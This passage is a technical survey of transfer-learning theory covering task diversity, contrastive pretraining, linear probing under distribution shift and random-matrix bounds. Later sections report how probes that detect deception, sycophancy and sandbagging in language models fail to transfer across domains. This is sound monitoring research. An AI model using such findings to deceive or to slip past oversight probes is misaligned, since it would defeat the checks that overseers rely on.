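The proof shows where task diversity enters. The joint fit has kd numbers in the feature map and kT in the heads, so its total squared error on the pretraining inputs is about σ²(kd + kT), up to a logarithm. Some of that error comes from whatever the learned map cannot express. Let R be the matrix for which ‖Ra‖² is the mean squared error that this causes on the new task's inputs when the true head is a. On the pretraining inputs it adds up to at least cn Σ‖Ra_t‖², up to a constant, and

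Σ‖Ra_t‖² = ‖RAᵀ‖² ≥ σ_k(A)² ‖R‖²,

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by cnσ_k(A)² gives a bound on ‖R‖². If σ_k(A) is tiny, the pretraining tasks can all go well while R stays large.

Du and colleagues assume heads of length about 1, so the squares of the k singular values of A add up to about T. Their diversity condition is that the smallest square is not far below the average, T/k. They also assume that the new head has no strongly preferred direction, so its expected error is about ‖R‖²/k. Combining these gives σ²(kd + kT)/(cnT). The kd part is the first term of the rate, and the kT part is at most σ²k/m when cn ≥ m, which the theorem requires. For a fixed new head, which might point along the worst-learned feature, the bound is up to k times larger.

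Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan analyse the same linear model under the stricter assumption that inputs have the same spread in every direction in every task. Their rate for a fixed new task is dk²/N + k/m, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of pretraining examples. This is close to Du and colleagues' rate for a fixed head. Tripuraneni and colleagues' main addition is an algorithm that averages the matrices y²xxᵀ over all pretraining examples and keeps the top k eigenvectors of the average. Du and colleagues instead assume that the learner finds the best joint fit, although that optimisation problem is not convex and can be computationally hard.

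This works because labels tend to be large when an input points along a direction that the tasks use. For a single task with a weight vector w of length 1, standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1, the expected matrix is 2wwᵀ + 2I. Its eigenvalue is 4 along w and 2 in every perpendicular direction. With many diverse tasks, the same calculation identifies the whole feature space. If there are roughly dk tasks, the method works even with a handful of examples per task, far too few to estimate any task's own weights, whereas Du and colleagues' theorem needs more than d examples per task.

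Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any estimator there is a feature map for which, with probability at least ¼, the sine of the largest principal angle is at least of order

max( √(dk/N), √(1/(νN)) ), where ν = σ_k(A)²/T.

A k-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space takes about dk numbers to describe, which explains the first expression. The second shows that poor diversity hurts every method, not just theirs. They also note that pretraining can do harm. If the squared sine is much larger than d/m, the error from wrong features may exceed the error from ignoring the pretraining data. For diverse tasks, their rate implies that pretraining avoids this harm when the pretraining set is more than about k² times as large as the new task's labelled set. Du and colleagues' average-case rate would lower this factor to about k.

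Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend task diversity to other losses and to nonlinear features and heads. Write C(H) for the complexity of the class of feature maps and C(F) for that of the heads. The excess risk is then at most of order

(1/ν) √( (C(H) + T·C(F)) / (nT) ) + √( C(F)/m ),

with ν now a more general measure of diversity. But all tasks must have the same input distribution, and Du and colleagues make the same assumption for their own nonlinear results. Only the linear theorem allows the inputs to shift between pretraining and the new task. None of these results allows a further shift between the new task's labelled data and its test data.

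### When extra tasks lower the error

These rates are upper bounds, so they can't show exactly when extra tasks help. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, answer that question for a simpler learner, which fits one weight vector to all tasks at once. Each of the n Gaussian inputs has one label for the main task and one for each of K auxiliary tasks. The learner minimises the main task's squared error plus the squared error of each auxiliary task j multiplied by λ_j. The solution is a weighted average of the tasks' separate least-squares solutions. Averaging reduces the variance but pulls the weights towards the solutions for auxiliary tasks that may differ from the main one.

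Let Λ be the sum of the λ_j, and p_j = λ_j/Λ the share of task j. Let σ_0² and σ_j² be the noise variances of the main task and of auxiliary task j. Write v = d/(n − d − 1), and let D be the mean squared difference between the main task's true predictions and the average of the auxiliary tasks' true predictions, weighted by the shares. The auxiliary tasks lower the expected error if and only if

Λ ( v(Σ p_j²σ_j² − σ_0²) + D ) < 2vσ_0².

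With a single auxiliary task whose noise equals that of the main task, the condition simplifies to ΛD < 2vσ_0². Suppose d = 100, n = 301 and σ_0² = 1, so that v = 0.5, and let D = 0.5. Any weight below 2 then helps. Another of Liu and colleagues' formulas gives 0.5 as the best weight, which lowers the excess error from 0.50 to 0.33. With n = 10,101, the same auxiliary task helps only at weights below 0.04, because there is little variance left to remove.

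The theorem assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, but the algebra also works under a shift if we replace d in v with tr(Σ_ood Σ_id⁻¹) and measure D on test inputs. A shift that increases the variance then makes auxiliary labels more valuable, provided the tasks still agree in the directions where test inputs vary more than training inputs.

Liu and colleagues also treat a two-layer linear network with a shared layer of width q and one head per task. If q is at least K + 1, the best fit is simply the separate least-squares solution for each task, so nothing transfers. A narrower network has to share features. Put the true weight vectors of all tasks into the columns of a matrix, multiply each auxiliary column by √λ_j, and let s_{q+1} be the (q+1)-th singular value of the result. Up to constants, the excess error on the main task is at most

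s_{q+1}² + ‖w_0‖²/(r − 1)² + (1/n)( d/(r − 1)² + q ),

where w_0 is the main task's true weight vector and r is a signal-to-noise ratio that must exceed 1. The first term is the loss from squeezing K + 1 tasks into q features, and it vanishes if they really share q features. When r is large, the variance is of order q/n instead of d/n. Unlike Du and colleagues' theorem, this one does not require the tasks to share a feature map exactly.

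The condition on r is a weak point. Here r is the ratio of a gap between singular values of the noiseless labels to the size of the noise, and the theorem requires it to exceed 1 for every draw of the noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so strictly speaking it can't meet this requirement, and the bound is better read as a guide to typical samples. In simulations with one auxiliary task and a network of width 1, the bound falls below the error of training alone once r is large, and so does the actual error.

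### Contrastive learning as a spectral decomposition

Pretraining often uses no labels. Contrastive learning, for example, changes each image at random, such as by cropping it or altering its colours. It trains a model to give similar features to two altered versions, or augmentations, of one image and dissimilar features to versions of different images. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pretrain this way on unlabelled images from two domains, such as sketches and photographs, then train a classifier with labels from the sketches only. Sketches and photographs hardly overlap, so density ratios are useless here, but augmentations provide another way to connect the two domains.

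Picture a graph with a node for each possible image. The edge between two images has a weight equal to the probability that they turn up as augmentations of the same original. Shen and colleagues analyse a version of contrastive learning with the loss

−2E[φ(x)·φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x)·φ(x′))²],

where x and x⁺ come from the same original and x and x′ are independent. If there are M equally likely images, G is the matrix of edge weights and the rows of Φ are the features, completing the square turns this loss into

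‖M²G − ΦΦᵀ‖² / M² + constant.

So pretraining again amounts to a low-rank approximation, but of a graph instead of a matrix of task weights. The best k features are the top k eigenvectors of G, each scaled in proportion to the square root of its eigenvalue.

Shen and colleagues consider four images of a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photo. An edge has weight ρ if it connects an image to itself, α if it connects images of the same class in different domains, β if it connects images of different classes in the same domain, and γ if both class and domain differ. The symmetry of the graph determines the four eigenvectors. The last column gives the eigenvalues for ρ = 10, α = 3, β = 4 and γ = 1, in arbitrary units.

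| Eigenvector | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ + α + β + γ | 18 |
| Domain | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ | 10 |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ | 8 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ρ + γ − α − β | 4 |

With k = 3, pretraining drops the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the mixed one whenever α and β both exceed γ. Among the remaining features, only "class" separates the two sketches, so a maximum-margin classifier trained on the sketches uses it and labels both photos correctly. The "domain" feature still separates sketches from photos perfectly, but it does no harm here because it occupies a separate direction. Feature-matching methods would try to remove it.

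Swapping α and γ makes augmentations connect a clock photo more strongly to a butterfly sketch than to a clock sketch. The eigenvalues of "class" and "mixed" become 4 and 8, and pretraining drops "class". The "mixed" feature also separates the sketches, but its sign flips between domains, so the classifier gets both photos wrong.

Shen and colleagues prove a version for r classes with n images per class and domain, where each edge of the graph is present at random with probability ρ, α, β or γ. The connectivity condition is

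ρ > max(α, β) and min(α, β) > γ.

With r + 1 features and a suitable penalty on the head, the error on the unlabelled domain falls as 1/n, and it falls faster the more α and β exceed γ. The theorem also covers more than two domains.

### Why a weak connection is enough

Real graphs are not this symmetric, and the requirement on β is unnecessary. Suppose the features reproduce the four-image graph exactly, so that the product of two images' features is proportional to their edge weight. If the head is the clock sketch's features minus the butterfly sketch's features, its output is proportional to α − γ on the clock photo and to γ − α on the butterfly photo. It therefore classifies both photos correctly whenever α > γ, regardless of β.

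HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, build a theorem for general graphs on this idea. They assume that the images form clusters, one for each class in each domain, such as bulldogs or tabby cats. Let u be the largest share of any image's edge weight that leaves its cluster. Let s be the smallest share that connects an image in the unlabelled domain to the labelled cluster of its own class. The theorem requires that

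- s is at least about eight times the share that connects any such image to a labelled cluster of another class, and
- s is at least about 8u².

If u is 1%, the second condition only asks for s to be 0.08% or more. HaoChen and colleagues also assume that no cluster falls apart into weakly connected pieces. Let g measure this internal connectedness. With at least twice as many features as clusters, the error is then at most of order

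r/(u²g⁴) · exp(−constant · sg²/u²).

The proof is difficult because connections inside clusters are far stronger than connections between them, and a small number of features reproduces the graph only roughly. HaoChen and colleagues therefore use a different head, which multiplies the mean features of each labelled class by the second-moment matrix of the features t − 1 times. This emphasises the directions where features vary most. In effect, it replaces the graph's normalised weight matrix with its t-th power, for which a low-rank approximation is much more accurate because small eigenvalues shrink fastest. The power describes a t-step random walk, so the head assigns an unlabelled image to the class whose labelled cluster a walk from that image is most likely to reach. If t is too large, the walk's endpoint no longer depends on where it started, so the theorem limits t to s/(8u²).

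Living-17 and Entity-30 are data sets built from ImageNet in which the domains contain different subtypes of the same classes. An ordinary linear probe reached 54.7% and 46.4% accuracy, respectively, on the unlabelled domain. The new head reached 67.4% and 62.3% with t = 1, and 72.0% and 65.1% with t = 2. The linear probe was more accurate on the labelled domain of both data sets, so choosing a head by its accuracy there would have selected the one that did worse on the unlabelled domain.

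### Testing the connectivity condition

Nobody can compute the edge weights for real images, but Shen and colleagues estimate them indirectly. They train a classifier to tell two groups of augmented images apart, such as clock photos and clock sketches, and use its error rate to measure how connected the groups are.

| Data set and classifier | Same class, other domain (α) | Other class, same domain (β) | Both differ (γ) |
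|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, trained from scratch | 36.6 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| DomainNet, trained from scratch | 27.4 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| DomainNet, starting from the pretrained model CLIP | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

In DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other styles of picture, α and β exceed γ in every row, though sometimes narrowly. Across 12 pairs of domains, a formula using only the ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in the accuracy of contrastive pretraining, after adjusting for the difficulty of each test domain. That is impressive for two fitted parameters, but 12 pairs is a small sample. The same formula explained only about 21% for methods without contrastive pretraining, which suggests that it captures something specific to contrastive learning.

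Shen and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the pretraining data. They kept only the Living-17 images that a domain classifier could most easily assign to a domain, which removed the ambiguous images that connect the domains. Accuracy on the unlabelled domain was 4% to 16% lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

The learned features also behave much as the theory predicts. On DomainNet, a classifier could identify an image's domain from them with about 8% error, compared with 14% for a network trained to match features, yet accuracy on the unlabelled domain was almost the same (44.9% compared with 45.8%). Directions that separate classes were nearly perpendicular to directions that separate domains. However, the class directions learned in the two domains were only loosely aligned, with an average cosine of 0.19 on DomainNet and 0.40 on Living-17, compared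 with 1 in the ideal example.

Estimating α and γ requires class labels from both domains, so a developer without test-domain labels can't run this check.

The condition fails on some data. *Connect Later* (2024) constructs a case where generic augmentations connect the wrong groups, so contrastive pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning has high OOD error. The pretrained features still separate the classes within each domain. The paper proposes keeping the pretraining and adding augmentations designed for the particular shift when training on the labels. For photographs from wildlife cameras, where new cameras bring new habitats, this means pasting the animal onto other backgrounds. *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), a thesis that presents the same method, explains that the targeted augmentations aren't enough without pretraining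 in the constructed example because they never reach some of the test inputs. Designing these augmentations requires knowing the kind of shift in advance.

*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) takes a more conventional approach and bounds how far the mean of each class may move between pretraining and later use. It also covers classes absent from pretraining. A bound on how far class means move is easier to interpret than a graph of augmentations, but it assumes that the distributions stay close, which Shen and colleagues' theorem does not.

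### Choosing the pretraining data

Under both theories, broad pretraining data should help. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on all the DomainNet domains together, instead of just the two in question, raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 51.7%.

In in-context learning, a pretrained transformer learns a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, describes a threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in the number of distinct pretraining tasks for linear regression. Below the threshold, the model behaves as though the new task must be one of its pretraining tasks. Above it, the model's predictions approach those of ridge regression with the best penalty, which also works for new tasks. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves guarantees under a distribution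 shift, but only if the test functions are ones that pretraining could have produced.

However, according to the same review, Azizian and Hasan prove that the choice of pretraining tasks involves a trade-off between robustness to shift and the number of examples that a new task needs. The linear model has a simple version of this trade-off. Adding pretraining tasks that depend on 100 further features protects against test tasks that need them, but it doubles k from 100 to 200. This doubles the head's error, which is of order σ²k/m, even for a new task that uses none of the added features.

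## Fitting a head on frozen features

Linear probing freezes a pretrained feature map and trains only a linear head on it, which takes less compute than other ways of using the map. Kumar and colleagues bound its OOD error when the labelled inputs have no component in many directions of the input space. In that case, least squares on the raw inputs has no unique solution, but a head on good features can still be accurate in the missing directions.

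### The closed-form head

Assume noiseless labels y = w⋆·x, where w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆. The ideal map B⋆ and the pretrained map B₀ each have k orthonormal rows, and pretraining has brought them close enough that σ_max(B⋆ − B₀) ≤ ε. The n training inputs lie in an m-dimensional subspace S, with k < m < d − k and n ≥ m.

Let the columns of F be m perpendicular unit vectors that span S. Each training input is then Fz for some vector z of m coordinates. With these coordinate vectors as the rows of Z, the data matrix is X = ZFᵀ. The frozen features of the training inputs are the rows of XB₀ᵀ, and least squares on them gives the head

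v̂ = (B₀XᵀXB₀ᵀ)⁻¹ B₀XᵀX B⋆ᵀv⋆.

Let θ be the largest principal angle between S and the feature space, which is the row space of B₀. If cos θ > 0, no direction in the feature space is perpendicular to S, and the inverse exists as long as the training inputs span S.

If B₀ = B⋆, the formula reduces to v̂ = v⋆, and the predictor is correct for every input, inside or outside S. With Kumar and colleagues' sizes of d = 10,000 and k = 100, and with m = 5,000, the labelled inputs never vary in half of the input directions, but they are more than enough to determine the head. Fitting the head doesn't require labels that reveal how the unseen directions affect each feature, because B₀ already contains that information from pretraining.

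### From feature error to prediction error

When B₀ differs from B⋆, adding and subtracting B₀ᵀv⋆ splits the error in the weights into two parts:

w⋆ − B₀ᵀv̂ = (B⋆ − B₀)ᵀv⋆ + B₀ᵀ(v⋆ − v̂).

The feature error, (B⋆ − B₀)ᵀv⋆, would remain even with the ideal head. Its length is at most ε‖v⋆‖, which equals ε‖w⋆‖ because the rows of B⋆ are perpendicular unit vectors. The other part is the head error, and substituting the formula for v̂ gives

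v⋆ − v̂ = (B₀XᵀXB₀ᵀ)⁻¹ B₀XᵀX (B₀ − B⋆)ᵀv⋆.

So the head is wrong only because the features are wrong. Least squares adjusts the head to compensate for the features' errors on S, which can make predictions worse outside S.

Kumar and colleagues bound the head error one factor at a time:

- The inverse stretches a vector by at most 1/σ_min(XB₀ᵀ)².
- B₀XᵀX stretches it by at most σ_max(X)², which equals σ_max(Z)² because the columns of F are perpendicular unit vectors.
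- The remaining vector, (B₀ − B⋆)ᵀv⋆, has length at most ε‖w⋆‖.

The angle enters through XB₀ᵀ = Z(FᵀB₀ᵀ). The smallest singular value of FᵀB₀ᵀ is cos θ by definition, so FᵀB₀ᵀ multiplies every length by at least cos θ, and Z then multiplies it by at least σ_min(Z). Hence σ_min(XB₀ᵀ) ≥ σ_min(Z) cos θ. If Σ_ood is the identity matrix, √L_ood is simply the length of w⋆ − B₀ᵀv̂, and adding the two parts gives

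√L_ood ≤ ε‖w⋆‖ ( 1 + σ_max(Z)² / (σ_min(Z)² cos²θ) ).

For any other Σ_ood, the right-hand side is multiplied by √σ_max(Σ_ood). Rotating B₀ changes the head but not the predictor, so ε can be the smallest distance between B⋆ and any rotation of B₀.

The ratio σ_max(Z)/σ_min(Z) measures how unevenly the training inputs spread within S. For Gaussian inputs, it is moderate once n ≥ 5m, by random-matrix theory. If S is randomly oriented, cos θ is at least roughly (√m − √k)/√d, ignoring logarithms. This bound is about 0.6 in the example above. Real data and features may not be randomly oriented, so cos θ could be much smaller.

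More labels do not remove this error, since ε and θ do not depend on n. Label noise of variance σ² adds at most kσ²/(σ_min(Z)² cos²θ) to the expected L_ood, but this bound shrinks roughly like 1/n because σ_min(Z)² grows with n.

### A two-dimensional case

Suppose w⋆ = (0.8, 0.6), the single ideal feature points the same way, and all training inputs lie on the first axis, so that cos θ = 0.8. This case has m = k = 1, which the theorem's assumptions exclude, but the algebra still works. Now suppose pretraining has rotated the feature away from the axis by a small angle φ, in radians. Ignoring terms in φ², the learned feature is

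(0.8 − 0.6φ, 0.6 + 0.8φ).

The feature error is (0.6φ, −0.8φ), which has length φ. To fit the training labels, the head must scale the first component back up to 0.8, so v̂ = 1 + 0.75φ. This adds a head error of −0.75φ × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6φ, −0.45φ). The first components cancel, so the training error is zero. The second components add up to −1.25φ, so the OOD error is 1/cos θ = 1.25 times as large as the rotation. If w⋆ is almost perpendicular to the axis, with cos θ = 0.1, the factor is 10 for a very small rotation.

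The general bound is much larger, giving 1 + 1/0.64 = 2.56 instead of 1.25, and 101 instead of 10. Much of the slack comes from bounding the factors separately. The product (B₀XᵀXB₀ᵀ)⁻¹B₀Xᵀ stretches a vector by at most 1/σ_min(XB₀ᵀ), so the bound can use σ_max(Z)/(σ_min(Z) cos θ) instead of its square. The bound also adds the lengths of the two errors, although the errors partly cancel.

When the training inputs spread evenly over S, linear probing maps w⋆ to B₀ᵀv̂ by an oblique projection, which moves vectors onto the feature space at a slant instead of perpendicularly. Signal processing uses the same operation to reconstruct signals from samples, and *Sampling and Reconstruction in Distinct Subspaces Using Oblique Projections* (2017) gives its norm as the reciprocal of the cosine of a subspace angle. This leads to the bound √L_ood ≤ ε‖w⋆‖/cos θ, which holds with equality in two dimensions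 for small rotations. *Beyond consistent reconstructions* (2013) proves similar angle-based error bounds and shows they are sharp.

### Does an accurate probe show that the features are good?

We can't compute ε for a real network because we don't know B⋆, and in-distribution accuracy is a poor substitute for ε. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe trained on ImageNet photographs was 79.7% accurate on new photographs but 46.4% accurate on sketches. Another probe, trained on satellite images of North America, was 49.1% accurate on images of that continent but 36.6% accurate on images of Africa and Europe.

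Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can be accurate even on a network with random weights, because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, about 100 random features were enough to recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly. But in wide random networks the coordinates accounted for only about a fifth of the features' variance, compared with 99% in a network trained to output them under a penalty on large weights.

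They also tested DINOv3, a pretrained image model, on computer-drawn scenes that show the same layouts of people and animals in two visual styles. The correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 within one style and 0.65 across styles. An untrained copy of the network scored 0.51 and 0.23, so pretraining contributed directions that still partly work when the style changes.

These correlations understate the problem because they don't reflect errors in the scale of the predictions. Kumar and colleagues' bound concerns squared error, so R² is the natural measure. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean and negative for anything worse. Across styles it fell as low as −58.8. Rescaling the predictions with labels from the new style raised it to only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

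The features also depend on which layer they come from. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes throughout a vision transformer, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The shift is between ImageNet and the new data set. Each probe was trained and tested on that same new data set, so the results measure the quality of the features, not whether a head transfers.

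On data very different from ImageNet, the last layers gave worse features than the middle ones. Fine-tuning the whole network on the new data made the last layer's features the best again. This suggests that the last layers had specialised in the pretraining task, and that the new images were not simply too hard.

Researchers usually probe the output of a whole transformer block. On CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise, the best block output gave 59.8% accuracy, while the best activations inside a block's feedforward network gave 63.4%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the activations did worse (85.3% compared with 92.1%). Having four times as many values as the block output doesn't alone explain the activations' advantage on noisy images, because the feedforward network's values just before the activation function are equally numerous and gave only 59.9%.

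### When the features contain the information but the head misses it

When a probe fails on a new domain, training another probe on labelled data from that domain helps find the cause. If the new probe also fails, the frozen features probably lack the information or contain it only in a nonlinear form. If it succeeds, the features contain the information and the original probe didn't use it properly.

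Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, made this comparison for Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm. They fine-tuned it on a series of simulated tasks, then changed the camera angle, lighting, object layout and other conditions. Linear probes on the frozen features estimated the positions of the arm's tip and of the object it was handling.

Probes trained under the original conditions did badly under the changed ones. For the object's position, their median R² was −1.32 on features that combine vision and language and −3.33 on features from the part of the model that generates actions. Probes trained under the changed conditions recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. In 93% of comparisons for the object and 97% for the arm, the original probe did worse under the changed conditions than it had under the original ones, and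 worse than the newly trained probe. The experiments used one model and one random seed.

A similar pattern appears when researchers use probes to detect deception from a language model's activations. They usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking scores 0.

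Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes lied. They tested it on two insider-trading scenarios and on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 for insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on the test domains reached between 0.869 and 0.950, even though they used only the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most.

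### How far probes for truth and deception transfer

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the same model for deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). The table gives the AUROC of the best of five probes on each test set. The best probe varied between test sets, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

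| Property | Held-out training-type data | New data in a similar format | New data in a different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | – | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 | – |

In the deception training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical answers, and only the instructions before them differ. The test set on which the probe scored 0.992 has the same design but only 54 examples. In the set on which it scored 0.706, the answers themselves differ. Another team's probe had scored 0.964 on that set with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that model size explains the gap, but they tested only an 8-billion-parameter model.

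A change of topic alone can be an easy test. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. Each topic had only 12 facts, and all the prompts followed the same template, so the probe may have learned traces of the template instead of anything about lying.

A probe can also rank examples from a new domain in almost exactly the wrong order. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained to tell true from false factual statements. Probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds.

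The linear theory offers a possible explanation. Suppose one feature records whether the statement is true, and another records whether it would be true without the word "not". The two features are identical on training data without negations, so their difference is always zero there. This corresponds to cos θ = 0, where the bound is infinite and the labels don't determine how to divide the weight between the features. A head that relies entirely on the second feature is perfect in training and wrong on every negated statement. If an early layer contains only the second feature, no head on that layer can fix this.

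### Whether one head can serve several domains

Even if a probe trained on the test domain succeeds, there may be no single head that works on both domains. Training a probe on both domains together can help determine whether one exists. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, λ measures this as the lowest joint error of any single head on the two domains.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement, such as definitions, empirical facts or facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to the other kinds. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on cases where the user had asked the model to be dishonest, so that a true statement violated the instructions. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best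 specialised probe, so a shared direction exists, but data from one domain are not enough to find it.

The researchers could explain which probes transfer by comparing their weight vectors. For probes w_A and w_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, they compute

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If w_A comes from the training domain and w_B from the test domain, it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains. The ordinary cosine between the vectors explained 56%. The result fits the formula for OOD error. When both probes are scaled so that their scores have variance 1,

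(w_A − w_B)ᵀΣ(w_A − w_B) = 2 − 2cos_Σ(w_A, w_B),

which is ΔᵀΣ_oodΔ with the test-domain probe in place of w⋆ and the covariance in place of the second-moment matrix. Computing the measure requires labels from the test domain, so it explains failures better than it predicts them.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of truth probes had a cosine below 0.5, and concludes that models have no universal direction for truth. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, not the 90° of orthogonal directions. The ordinary cosine also counts thousands of directions that barely affect the scores. Ying and colleagues' joint probe is stronger evidence, because it is a single direction that works across their domains.

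### Training probes that transfer better

The joint probe of Ying and colleagues was trained on labels from every domain, so its accuracy is not an OOD result. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses a stricter test, scoring probes on data sets left out of training. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other data sets. When probes were trained on several data sets and tested on the one left out, scores for Mistral-7B, another language model, rose by 42 and 33 percentage points on two of them. The older GPT-2 models gained at most about 5 points, which suggests that their features limited the scores.

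More varied training data are not always necessary. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements ranked answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This suggests that clean examples of the right contrast can be more useful for training than examples from the test domain.

Another approach is to give the head fewer directions to use. Yoo and Skapars fitted their probe on role-playing data but used labels from the test domain to choose 8 to 15 of the 100 main directions. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading scenario and from 0.606 to about 0.83 on sandbagging. Choosing the same number of directions by highest variance did much worse on both.

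Without using test labels, a language model described each direction from its most extreme examples and rated how well it would generalise. The 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, changed the labels instead. An ordinary probe for factual errors can learn, for example, that wrong answers tend to be longer, which may not hold on other data. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Every answer appears equally often with each word, so the probe can't use the answer's length alone to tell whether the word is correct.

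With the model Gemma-2-2b-it, a small nonlinear probe trained this way on trivia questions scored 0.759 on new trivia and 0.653 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. A conventional probe scored 0.769 on the new trivia and 0.541 on PopQA. Across three models, probes trained on the new labels transferred better in five of six comparisons. However, the two kinds of probe also read activations at different positions in the text, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

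These probes needed many directions. With only the 16 directions of greatest variance, the Gemma probe kept 72% of its above-chance score on trivia, but its score on PopQA was indistinguishable from chance. With 256 directions, it kept 94% on trivia and all of its score on PopQA. Small subsets worked for Yoo and Skapars, which is compatible with this result because they selected directions by how well they transferred. In both studies, a direction's variance in the training data was a poor guide to whether it would matter on new data.

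## Lower bounds on the singular values of random matrices

The bound that Kumar and colleagues prove for linear probing divides by σ_min(Z)², where the rows of Z are the training inputs in coordinates for the subspace S. The error of least squares also grows as the smallest singular value shrinks. If the rows of X are the training inputs, label noise of standard deviation σ causes a weight error of standard deviation σ/σ_min(X) in the worst direction. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) span the plane, but the matrix with these rows has σ_min = 0.007, so noise of standard deviation 1 causes a weight error of standard deviation about 140. Random sampling can produce such a matrix, so a proof has to show that it rarely does. The lower bound one can prove on σ_min depends heavily on what one assumes about the inputs.

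### From column distances to σ_min

The smallest singular value of a matrix A is the smallest length of Av over all unit vectors v. It is zero exactly when some column is a linear combination of the others, and small when some column is close to such a combination.

To make this precise, suppose every column a_i lies at distance at least h from the span of the others. Take any v of length 1. Its m squared entries add up to 1, so some entry v_i has size at least 1/√m. Pulling that entry out gives

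Av = v_i ( a_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_j/v_i) a_j ).

The sum is a combination of the other columns, so the bracket has length at least h. Hence ‖Av‖ ≥ h/√m for every v, and

σ_min(A) ≥ h/√m.

The factor √m is sometimes needed. For example, if two unit columns meet at a small angle φ, each is at distance sin φ ≈ φ from the line spanned by the other, while σ_min = √(1 − cos φ) ≈ φ/√2.

### Inputs with a density

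*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea under a very weak assumption. Let W be an n-by-k matrix whose rows are independent draws from a distribution with a density, which means that any set of zero volume has probability zero. Let U be a second matrix of the same kind, independent of W, and let [W U] be the two matrices side by side, with n at least its number of columns. By Lemma 3, for every δ > 0 there is a constant c_δ > 0 such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both σ_min(W) and σ_min([W U]) exceed c_δ. The paper's theorem on self-training needs the bound on σ_min([W U]).

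The proof for W has four steps:

- Keep only k of the n rows. Deleting rows can only shorten Wv, so σ_min of the remaining square matrix is no larger than σ_min(W).
- Fix all but one of these rows. They span at most k − 1 dimensions, a set of zero volume, so the chance that the last row lands within h of their span tends to zero as h does. Choose h so small that this chance is below δ/k.
- Add up the k chances. With probability at least 1 − δ, every row is more than h away from the span of the others.
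- Transpose the matrix, which leaves its singular values unchanged, and apply the column-distance bound.

The published proof ends with a lower bound of h instead of h/√k, and the example of two nearly parallel vectors shows that h is wrong in general. The lemma still holds, because its conclusion is only that some positive c_δ exists. The same argument works for [W U], since two independent random matrices with densities also have a joint density.

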